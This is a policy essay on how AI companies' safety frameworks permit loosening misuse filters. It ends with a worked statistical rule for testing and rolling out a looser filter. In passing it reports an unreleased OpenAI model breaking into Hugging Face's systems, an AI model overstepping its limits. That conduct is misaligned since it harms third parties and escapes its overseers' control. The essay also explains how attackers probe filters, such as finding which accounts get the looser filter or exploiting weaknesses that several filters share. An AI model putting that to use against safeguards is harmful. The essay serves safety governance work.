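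| Framework | When safeguards may become weaker | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on safeguards it has described | It will keep to them "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations" | How much extra risk is too much |
| Anthropic, when it is ahead of its rivals | It will delay a very capable model until it can make a strong case for safety, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" | How large a lead must be |
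| OpenAI | It "could adjust" its requirements after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, on three further conditions | What counts as a meaningful increase in risk |
| Google DeepMind | Its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | How many developers, and how similar |

Anthropic describes its safeguards in a Risk Report every three to six months. It may depart from that description if it reports the departure later, usually in the next Risk Report. Since a report may describe the company as it was up to 30 days earlier, the public could first learn of a loosened safeguard about seven months after the change. Anthropic must also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk, which is a weaker commitment than promising not to make changes that do.

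Anthropic's plan for chemical and biological weapons is stricter. The company intends to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first constitutional classifiers and to "maintain equally or more robust measures over time". This is like a non-inferiority margin of zero in a clinical trial. Comparing new classifiers with the first ones also guards against a series of small declines, as the FDA does by comparing new devices with the original. But Anthropic does not say how it measures robustness. When it loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, it published no miss rate, so outsiders could not check whether the new filter was as robust as the old one. Anthropic could also argue that the broad launch filter went beyond what the policy required, because it had judged Fable 5 to be below the threshold for novel weapons.

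For each safeguard, OpenAI identifies a way to measure how well the safeguard works and an "efficacy threshold". The evidence goes to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI may summarise or redact what it makes public. This rule would be more useful if OpenAI published the thresholds and results, because outsiders could then check whether a looser filter still met the thresholds.

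Both companies also accept looser safeguards for trusted users. Anthropic exempts some of them from its classifiers. OpenAI may argue that a model is safe because of who can use it. One example it gives of supporting evidence is gradually widening access while watching for abuse.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

The Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks AI abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before release. At the Critical level, a model needs safeguards even during development.

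In April 2025 OpenAI added a section to its safety framework on what it might do if another developer released a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously. It could then lower its own requirements in that area, but only if it judged that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully increase, publicly acknowledged the change, kept its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and provided information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after it was added.

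The clause and the moving baseline in Anthropic's jailbreak scale both rest on the assumption that a filter does little good if people can get the same help elsewhere. Whether that is true depends on who gets past each filter. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack. OpenAI's filter stops 95 of them, and the filter on a rival's equally capable model stops only 60. Everyone OpenAI stops then tries the rival. Under the clause, OpenAI might lower its rate to 61% and still be more protective than the rival.

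| Who gets past the filters | People who get help before the change | People who get help after it |
|---|---|---|
| The most skilled, who succeed against either filter | 40 | 40 |
| Anyone, by separate luck each time | 43 | about 63 |

If getting past a filter depends only on skill, the change does no harm, because the 39 people who now get past OpenAI's filter could have used the rival's model anyway. If it depends only on luck, the number of people who get help rises by almost half. Both probably matter, and OpenAI would need to find out how much each matters before it could judge the effect on overall risk. The framework gives no method for finding this out and no figure for a "meaningful" increase.

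OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, which prevents an endless race to lower safeguards because OpenAI could not go below the worst developer. But OpenAI's minimum then depends on how weak that developer's safeguards are. The clause also does not require OpenAI to restore its old safeguards if the rival later fixes its model.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's safeguards in a less visible way. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments". It could apparently accept a weaker filter because similar help is available elsewhere, without making the public acknowledgement that the clause requires.

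OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to decide which models are dangerous. A model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help than the tools available in 2021. A rival's release therefore cannot move a model back below the threshold, though it can affect what OpenAI must do about that model.

A company can also end a requirement by no longer tracking the danger it addresses. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of areas for further research. It argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that other policies already forbid political manipulation. That may be right, but the three conditions in the clause on rivals don't apply to such a change.

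### Whether the clause still stands

The clause appears to remain in force as of December 2026, although OpenAI has said it is rewriting the whole framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and a second model, Astra, seemed close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI then announced the rewrite, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it still linked to the April 2025 framework. There is no clear sign that a new version has come out since.

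The order of these events matters because OpenAI had left part of the framework unfinished. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that in 2025 the company defined the Critical level but not the safeguards that a Critical model would need. OpenAI committed to halting development of any such model until it had specified them, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It then set out the required safeguards in the same announcement that labeled Astra Critical.

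The preset threshold helped by obliging OpenAI to treat Astra differently from earlier models. OpenAI set the threshold more than a year before a model reached it, but seems to have decided on the safeguards only when it had a particular model to release. A company that decides this late knows which safeguards it can have ready in time, and may be tempted to require only those.

### Anthropic's rewrite

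Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under either of two conditions, neither of which depended on what rivals did: the model was far enough below the danger thresholds, or Anthropic had applied a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, and checked that the model did not need more.

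The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its plans whatever others do. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both limited to models that could automate AI research or greatly speed it up. One is when it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case Anthropic will at least match them. Neither promise applies if its rivals are close behind and careless, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most. An April amendment clarified that the company may still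 pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so.

Anthropic (2026) attributed the rewrite to what it had learned in two and a half years. The company had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time such trials ended. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. Some of the safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described the highest standard of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

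Anthropic also argues that if one careful developer paused, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. It could have kept its old promise by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

That last choice was more honest than quietly weakening the definitions. But the reasons do not fully address the critics' objection that Anthropic had presented its promise as unconditional. If Anthropic had meant to pause only when others did, it could have written that in 2023. A promise to pause matters most when a company cannot build adequate safeguards, so the difficulty of building them is a weak reason for dropping the promise. The argument about careless rivals is stronger, but Anthropic could have foreseen them from the start.

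Anthropic's review also contains some of the best evidence for preset conditions. The company says its old policy pushed it to build increasingly accurate classifiers, because it needed them to meet the ASL-3 standard. It met that standard, which it had defined in detail, but found it could not promise to reach the higher levels, which it had left largely undefined.

### Thresholds that changed shortly before use

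Smaller amendments can matter as much as a rewrite, depending on when they are made. Anthropic publishes a dated history of its policy, which allows some useful comparisons.

In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the limit to six months because the company thought short deadlines led to rushed tests. The policy also stopped naming in advance the tests that would show whether a model was dangerous. Instead, staff would have to argue that each model was far enough below the thresholds. Anthropic said that fixed tests may miss new dangers or flag models as dangerous too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These objections are reasonable, but the new approach gives the company more room to choose its evidence after it has seen the results.

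In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Later that month, it applied the standard to a model for the first time. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from many users getting past the filters, and that a few dishonest employees would hardly affect that danger.

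On 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Fable 5, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

| | February 2026 | From 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model must be able to do | Significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| How bad the weapon could be | Far worse than COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

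The new threshold is easier to reach in one respect, since the weapon need not be as destructive, and probably harder in another, since replacing an expert takes more than helping a team that already has one. Anthropic then judged that Fable 5 fell short of the new threshold, though less clearly than earlier models. It said it revised the threshold to "better track the threat model of concern", and the change may have been an improvement. But the company had almost certainly tested Fable 5 before it made the change, and outsiders cannot tell whether the model would have crossed the old threshold. Anthropic could have made this clear by reporting its judgment of Fable 5 under both definitions.

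### What a review of 12 frameworks found

These problems are common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic's framework, which it has since rewritten, scored highest at 34%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 54%.

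The researchers say that to set a good trigger in advance, a company chooses one measure of danger, such as a model's score on a test of weapons knowledge, and one measure of how well its safeguards work. If the danger measure reaches a set value, the safeguard measure must reach its own set value, or the company pauses. Both values should follow from a stated limit on how much risk the company will accept. All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating such a limit, and they often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" that nobody can measure.

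Most of the companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing, and tended to promise to develop safeguards instead of naming them in advance. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which the researchers warn could lower standards across the industry. Some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification.

The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, so a company with a vague framework may still run careful filters. But a vague framework gives little help in deciding whether to loosen those filters. A numerical trigger could guide decisions to loosen safeguards as well as to tighten them. If a company had written that its filter must stop 95% of the harmful requests in a fixed test for as long as its model could do certain dangerous tasks, it would know what a replacement filter had to achieve.

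### The November 2026 release pause

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced two separate decisions: Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and it had paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) covers the training delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treats the two decisions as one, but quotes Amodei's explanation of the release pause. The pause would last "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", which did not yet meet the standard that Anthropic thought more capable models needed.

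This is better than a date alone, because it ties the release to the safeguard that was not good enough. But the explanation Johnson quotes includes no catch rate, test or deadline, and any improvement would satisfy its literal wording. Anthropic must have some standard in mind, since it found that the classifiers fell short. If it published that standard before the new classifiers were ready, outsiders could later check whether the pause had ended because of the evidence.

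Without a published test, Anthropic could end the pause for other reasons. It had sold shares to the public for the first time eleven days earlier, and it could lose customers if it went a long time without a new model. Not all the pressure favoured loosening, however. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares jumped on the news and that Anthropic was facing growing criticism from people concerned about AI safety. But Johnson also reports Amodei's suggestion that Anthropic would not stand by while competitors passed it, so a strong release from a rival might put more pressure on Anthropic to end the pause than the stock market did.

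### Who may change a framework

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, propose amendments to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. Anthropic also keeps a log of changes. Its website offers redlines, copies that mark every change, for several versions but lists none for the February 2026 rewrite. Marking up a complete rewrite would have been messy, but readers needed a comparison with the old text most for that change.

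OpenAI gives its management more control. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, then the chief executive or a delegate decides. Management appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board may reverse it. OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year and includes a list of the main changes, but has not set a notice period.

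Anthropic requires extra approval when it justifies going ahead largely because other developers already pose similar risks. Both the board and the trust must then approve its Risk Report, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can otherwise approve themselves. OpenAI could usefully add the same requirement to its own clause on rivals, which leaves the final decision to executives who feel the competition.

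An outside organisation also reviews, about once a year, whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. Anthropic would pass this review even if it loosened a filter too far, as long as it filed the right report.

Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work with a company's models and staff, may be able to look deeper because they have much the same access as employees. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced such access for six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Johnson also lists the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture among the embedded organisations. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, including METR. OpenAI can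 redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

Embedded evaluators could see the internal standard for Anthropic's classifiers and report whether the company met it before ending the release pause. If they recorded the standard beforehand, they could also tell whether it had changed. So far their role is to assess and report, and the company still makes the decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law requiring embedded evaluators at frontier AI companies.

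### What state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Unlike a device maker changing its FDA-cleared plan, the developer does not need the government's approval, so it may weaken a safeguard up to 30 days before publishing its reasons.

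Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so one fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The duty to justify changes may have more effect than the fine, because it creates a public record that journalists, investors and courts can compare with what the company does.

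New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its rules on publishing and changing a framework closely follow California's. Illinois will add a stronger check by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Its law, signed in July 2026, is the first in any state to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor may catch a company that loosens a safeguard in breach of its framework, but may find no breach if the company amends the framework first.

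The laws may also not cover the companies' best-known promises. OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to show how it meets California and European Union requirements, and it describes its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond current law. Anthropic likewise uses a Frontier Compliance Framework for legal requirements and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Courts have not yet decided which documents the fines apply to. If they apply only to the compliance documents, a company could drop a promise to pause without changing any document it is legally required to follow.

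## A worked rule for loosening a misuse filter

The published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not give a number that a looser filter would have to reach. A rule with such numbers can be short, as in the example below. The company, the filter and all the figures are invented.

The company runs a chatbot with a filter for biology questions. In tests, the filter misses 1% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. Engineers have trained a replacement that they hope will wrongly block only 0.5%. Before anyone tests the replacement, the company publishes this rule.

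| Part of the rule | What the company commits to |
|---|---|
| Proposed change | Replace the old filter with the new one for ordinary biology, but not for the most dangerous subjects |
| Benefit | The new filter must wrongly block less than 1% of 20,000 ordinary requests |
| Harm | Both filters face the same 5,000 harmful requests, which their developers have never seen |
| Margin | The miss rate may rise by no more than 0.5 percentage points |
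| Looks | One look at the test results, then continuous monitoring during the rollout |
| Who decides | An independent panel keeps the test requests and announces a pass or a fail |
| After a pass | Executives may start the rollout, but do not have to |
| After a fail | The old filter stays, and the engineers get one more attempt, on new requests |
| Rollout | 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% of users for two weeks each, then everyone |
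| After an alarm | The old filter returns automatically for all users |
| Expiry | Permission lapses after six months, or when the underlying model changes |

Researchers have already proposed most of these parts. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, describe a very similar test for replacing one AI model with another. The developer sets the margins first, compares both models on the same examples, and keeps the old model if the new one fails. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, adds a small trial release, a way to undo the update, and a limit on how much a series of changes may worsen the system in total. Neither proposal is about misuse filters, and neither has yet been tried on a large system in public use.

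If 100 of every million requests are harmful, the old filter lets 1 of them through, and the rule's margin would allow the new filter to let through an average of 1.5. The new filter would also stop blocking about 15,000 harmless requests. The company is therefore willing to accept one extra harmful answer for every 30,000 harmless requests it stops blocking. It would not accept that tradeoff for the most dangerous subjects, so the rule excludes them.

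### How many harmful requests the test needs

The benefit is easy to measure because harmless requests are plentiful. If the new filter wrongly blocks 100 of 20,000 harmless requests, the upper limit on its true rate of wrongful blocks is about 0.6%, well under the required 1%.

Misses are harder to measure. Suppose first that the company gives each filter its own set of harmful requests. The number it needs for each filter is roughly

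n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the current miss rate and d is the margin. The 1.96 limits the chance of passing a filter that is exactly 0.5 points worse to 2.5%. The 1.28 gives a filter that is just as good as the old one a 90% chance of passing. With p = 0.01 and d = 0.005, the first term is about 10.5, the second is 0.0198, and n comes to about 8,300 requests per filter.

The number of requests needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so a company that would accept an increase of only 0.1 points needs 25 times as many, or about 208,000 per filter.

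The test needs far fewer requests if both filters are given the same ones. Only requests that one filter catches and the other misses help show which filter is better. In the formula, the share of requests on which the filters disagree replaces 2p(1 − p). Two filters from the same company will probably miss many of the same requests, which keeps that share small.

| Design | Requests for a 0.5-point margin | Requests for a 0.1-point margin |
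|---|---|---|
| Separate requests for each filter | 8,300 per filter | 208,000 per filter |
| Same requests, misses unrelated | 8,300 in total | 208,000 in total |
| Same requests, half the misses shared | 4,200 in total | 105,000 in total |
| Same requests, 80% of the misses shared | 1,700 in total | 42,000 in total |

The figure of 1,700 is too low. The filters would disagree on only about seven requests, and the formula is unreliable for such small numbers. A more careful calculation gives about 2,500. The invented company expects its filters to share half their misses, which raises the result of the careful calculation to about 4,700. The company rounds this up to 5,000.

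If a biologist can write and check 20 realistic harmful requests a day, 5,000 will take about a year and 208,000 about 40 years. A language model could write variations much faster, but variations on one request tend to succeed or fail together. If the 5,000 requests are made up of ten versions each of 500 originals, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the test is only about as informative as one with 900 unrelated requests. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, found the same problem at Uber, where treating repeated actions by one user as independent produced too many false alarms.

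### Two possible results

The table shows two results that the panel might get from its 5,000 requests.

| | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Both filters miss | 25 | 25 |
| Only the old filter misses | 25 | 25 |
| Only the new filter misses | 28 | 40 |
| Miss rate, old and new | 1.00% and 1.06% | 1.00% and 1.30% |
| Upper limit on the increase | 0.35 points | 0.62 points |
| Decision | Pass | Fail |

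Result B fails even though the measured increase of 0.3 points is inside the margin. The difference between the filters is also not statistically significant, so a company that kept the old filter only if the new one was proven worse would have released the new one.

That weaker rule can be very permissive. In one simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a new model was slightly worse than allowed in one of 32 categories. It passed 99.7% of the time under a rule that blocked release only on proof of harm, and 2.6% of the time under a non-inferiority rule like the one above. The weaker rule also gets easier to pass as the data get worse, which rewards a company for running a small test.

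The stricter rule will reject some acceptable filters. A new filter with a true miss rate of 1.2% is well inside the margin, but it would pass this test slightly less than half the time. When Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on a public dataset of digits, it kept the old model in every run because there were too few examples to certify a new one. A company that wants to loosen its filters therefore has good reason to pay for a large test.

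The panel tests only one new filter at a time, because testing many would bring back the problem of repeated looks. In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues tested 100 models that were all slightly too harmful and released any that passed. Without a correction, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. The engineers can compare any number of filters on their own data, but they must choose one before the panel's test. The rule allows a second attempt, which raises the chance of passing a filter exactly at the margin from 2.5% to just under 5%.

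### Starting with 1% of users

A filter can pass the test and still fail in use, perhaps because the software has a fault or because real requests differ from the test ones. Technology companies usually deal with this by releasing a change to a small random share of users first. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, Uber gives a new feature to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and finally 100% of users, and can withdraw it if it does worse than the old version. Until the last stage, an equally large random group keeps the old version for comparison. Netflix similarly monitors its software releases continuously, according to *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022). For AI agents, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends gradual releases with automatic conditions for continuing or reversing them.

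Before the 1% stage, the company can run the new filter silently on live traffic while the old one still makes every decision, and have reviewers read the requests that only the old filter would block. This carries no risk and would reveal a crude fault within hours. The company still would not learn how attackers will respond, because they can only probe a filter that is in force.

### An alarm that staff can check after every event

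During the rollout, staff will want to check the results every day. Alpha spending allows repeated looks, but it divides a fixed amount of allowable error over a planned amount of data. Vaccine researchers have long needed monitoring that is closer to continuous, so they can stop quickly if a vaccine causes a rare injury.

*Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes one of the largest examples, a trial of the rotavirus vaccine RotaTeq in about 70,000 infants. An earlier vaccine, RotaShield, had left the market after it caused a dangerous bowel obstruction in about 1 in 10,000 recipients. Half the infants in the new trial got the vaccine and half got a placebo, so if the vaccine was harmless, each new case of the obstruction was equally likely to come from either group. An independent board learned which group each case came from and compared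 the running count with a boundary set before the trial. A harmless vaccine had a 6% chance of crossing the boundary, and one as risky as RotaShield had at least an 85% chance.

The hypothetical company can treat its misses the same way. During the rollout, it assigns the old and new filters to equal, randomly chosen shares of users. Whenever reviewers confirm that a harmful request got through, they record which group it came from. If the new filter is no worse than the old one, each miss has at most a one-half chance of coming from the new filter's group.

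The company then runs an imaginary betting game against the new filter, a method statisticians call testing by betting:

1. It starts with 1 unit of imaginary money.
2. Before each confirmed miss, it stakes half its money on the miss coming from the new filter's group.
3. If the miss does come from that group, the company's money grows by half. Otherwise, the money shrinks by half.
4. If the money ever reaches 20 units, the alarm sounds and the old filter returns.

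Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026), in *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, give the general formula:

W(t) = W(t − 1) × (1 + λv)

Here W is the money, λ is the share staked (0.5 in this game), and v is the payoff, which is +1 for a miss in the new filter's group and −1 for one in the old filter's group. The next table shows one possible series of 13 misses.

| Next misses | Money afterwards |
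|---|---|
| 2 from the new filter's group | 2.25 |
| 1 from the old filter's group | 1.13 |
| 4 from the new filter's group | 5.70 |
| 1 from the old filter's group | 2.85 |
| 5 from the new filter's group | 21.62 |

The alarm sounds after the thirteenth miss, when 11 have come from the new filter's group and 2 from the old one's. An ordinary test would have reached a p-value below 0.05 after the eleventh miss, but it would not have been valid because the data had been checked so many times.

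The betting test is valid however often the company checks the results, because nobody can expect to make money in a fair game. If more than 1 in 20 gamblers could turn 1 unit into 20 and then stop, the average gambler would finish with more than 1 unit. A filter that is no worse than the old one therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever setting off the alarm. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls this result Ville's inequality. A company that wanted at most a 1% chance of a false alarm would set the alarm at 100 units instead of 20.

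The stake determines which problems set off the alarm quickly. A stake of half is best if the new filter lets through three times as many harmful requests as the old one, and the alarm then goes off after roughly 25 confirmed misses on average. If the new filter lets through only 50% more, which the margin allows, the money tends to shrink and the alarm will probably stay silent.

Reviewers may also change their minds about an event. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, give an example from vaccine monitoring. Four patients fall ill, and if the vaccine is harmless, each illness has a one-in-three chance of occurring in the period just after the injection. If all four occur then, the p-value is about 0.012. If one diagnosis turns out to belong to the later period, the p-value rises to 0.11. Silva and Maro propose making the test strict enough in advance to tolerate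 a limited number of such corrections. That suits vaccines, because a false alarm can frighten parents away from a good vaccine. A false alarm about the filter only keeps some harmless requests blocked for longer, so the company should bring the old filter back first and check the labels afterwards.

### What each stage can detect

Suppose the chatbot gets 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The old filter would let 10 of those through, and reviewers would later find half of them. The table shows how many confirmed misses the company can expect from both groups together in each two-week stage.

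| Share of users on each filter | If the filters are equally good | If the new one misses three times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 3 |
| 5% | 7 | 14 |
| 20% | 28 | 56 |
| 50% | 70 | 140 |

The first stage can detect little except a complete breakdown. If the new filter missed three times as many requests, the alarm would probably sound a few days into the 20% stage, after about 25 extra harmful answers.

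Starting with 50% of users instead of 5% would cause about the same number of extra harmful answers, because the misses would happen ten times as fast but trigger the alarm ten times as soon. Starting with a small share is useful mainly because reviewers need time to confirm a miss. If a software fault switched the new filter off and reviewers took two days to notice, about 2,000 harmful requests would get through after a full launch, but only about 20 at the 1% stage.

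Moving to the next stage because no alarm has sounded is the weak kind of rule, which treats a failure to detect harm as evidence of safety. It is acceptable here because the filter has already passed a test that required evidence of safety. If a company relied on the rollout alone, a filter twice as bad as the old one could easily reach half its users.

The company could also use a harm budget to set the shares. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) proposes a method in which a company decides beforehand how much total harm a release may cause and what chance of exceeding that limit it will accept. Suppose the budget is 25 extra harmful answers, and the company plans for a filter that misses three times as many requests. Two weeks at 1% would use up about 3 of the 25, and the remaining 22 would allow a share of about 8% in the next stage. In the full method, good early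 results permit a larger share because they make a bad outcome less likely.

At the end of the rollout, no group has the old filter, so the coin toss ends too. Keeping a small group on the old filter would provide weaker evidence than keeping equal groups. If 90% of users had the new filter, 90% of misses would come from them even if both filters were equally good. Each miss from that group would therefore be weak evidence against the new filter, and even with the highest possible stake, it would take 29 in a row to set off the alarm, compared with 5 if the groups were equal. The company therefore has to learn what it can from the comparison before it gives everyone the new filter.

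### Attackers who learn

The test and the rollout both measure the new filter against current attacks, but some attackers will study the filter and change their requests. Suppose the old filter misses 1% of test requests at random, while the new one misses every request in one family that makes up 1% of the test and catches the rest. Both therefore get the same test result. But if a fifth of attackers discover that family and switch to it, the new filter's miss rate rises to about 21%.

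Many statistical guarantees do not cover data that change over time. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that some methods for approving a series of updates control errors only if the process generating the data stays the same. The betting test is less vulnerable to such changes because it compares two groups over the same period. If the number of attacks suddenly doubles, it doubles for both filters and the bet stays fair. However, an attacker with several accounts could work out which ones have the looser filter and use only those. Assigning people to filters by verified identity or payment method, rather than by account, would make this harder. Attackers also have less reason to study a filter that only 1% of users have, so it may look better in the early stages than it is.

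The best partial remedy is fresh red-teaming, which means paying people to attack the filter before criminals do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes that testers continue throughout a model's use and measure how long they need to get harmful requests answered. The developer converts that time into an estimate of risk and promises to fix a growing problem within a set period, a month in the paper's example, before the risk crosses a limit. The invented company could add a similar condition to each stage. Outside testers would spend 200 hours on each filter, and the rollout would stop if they broke the new filter much sooner than the old one.

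Good testers follow up whatever looks promising, which breaks the assumptions of ordinary statistical tests. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues solve this with a method based on betting in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026). Testers can choose each case in light of the last one and stop when they like, and they sometimes reach a firm conclusion after only 20 cases. The method can prove that a system has a weakness, but if testers find none, that proves only that their approach did not work, unless they are good enough to find any weakness that exists.

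### Test requests that do not resemble real attacks

An average can hide a serious weakness even if attackers never adapt. Suppose 90% of the test requests are easy and the new filter misses 0.1% of them, while the other 10% are hard and it misses 9.1%. Its average miss rate is 1%, but if half of real attacks are hard, the true rate is 4.6%. Clymer and colleagues say a developer has to defend the assumption that test requests represent real ones, but no formula can establish it.

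Separate limits for each category would help. Zhang and colleagues prove that a company can test every category at the full 2.5% without raising the overall chance of a wrong release, because a bad filter would still have to pass the test in the category where it is bad. But testing ten categories with the same margin would take about 50,000 requests instead of 5,000, so most companies would have to accept wider margins for the less dangerous categories.

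An expiry date limits how long an outdated test can justify a looser filter. In *SAGE*, Eslamimehr (2026) proposes that each release carry a signed document listing its test results, thresholds, approvals, rollback procedure and expiry date. In the invented rule, permission lapses after six months unless the filter passes again on a test set that includes attacks reviewers have found since. The panel should also compare every later filter with the original, as the FDA recommends for devices, to prevent a gradual decline. Statisticians call this "bio-creep", and *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found in simulations that it occurred regularly under policies without error control.

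### Harms too rare to count

The rotavirus trial was one of the largest ever run before a vaccine's approval, but it could not rule out a moderate increase in risk. Its designers expected only about eight cases of the bowel obstruction among the first 60,000 infants, so they required only that the upper limit on the vaccine's relative risk be no higher than 10. Heyse and colleagues point out that no single study can prove there is no risk.

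A chatbot company that worries about an engineered pandemic is in a much worse position, because it cannot wait for even one case, and a single case would exceed any budget for harm it could set. It can measure at most how often the filter misses requests that might lead to a pandemic.

The company can instead apply the rule only to requests below a severity cap. Requests above the cap stay blocked no matter how many harmless ones the company could unblock. After one confirmed miss above the cap, the company restores the old filter without waiting for the betting test. Eslamimehr proposes a similar order of priorities, in which usefulness cannot make up for a catastrophic risk above a fixed ceiling. The cap's drawback is that researchers who work on the most dangerous organisms would gain nothing from the new filter and would need trusted access instead.

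Extra filters behind the main one protect against rare harms less than their number suggests. If two filters each miss 1% of requests and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 in 10,000 requests gets past both. But filters trained on similar data tend to miss the same requests. Eslamimehr shows that if a shared weakness makes both filters miss 0.5% of requests, the combined miss rate is about 0.51%, and adding more filters with the same weakness cannot bring it below 0.5%.

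### Models that change during the rollout

Some filters depend closely on the model they protect. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tested small classifiers of this kind, called probes, by updating the underlying model without changing the probe or its threshold. In one case, the share of harmless requests that the probe wrongly flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. As in Chakraborty's simulation, the AUC hardly changed, so it would not have revealed the problem. In another case, the threshold became too permissive.

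A model update in the third week of a rollout would therefore mix two changes together. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists updates during a study as a threat to the study's validity and suggests fixing the model version until the study ends. The company can do that for eight weeks unless it has to repair an urgent security flaw. In that case, it should pause the rollout and repeat the 5,000-request test on the updated model. It also has to retest the old filter, since a fallback that worked with the previous model may not work with the updated one.

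### Users who never agreed to a trial

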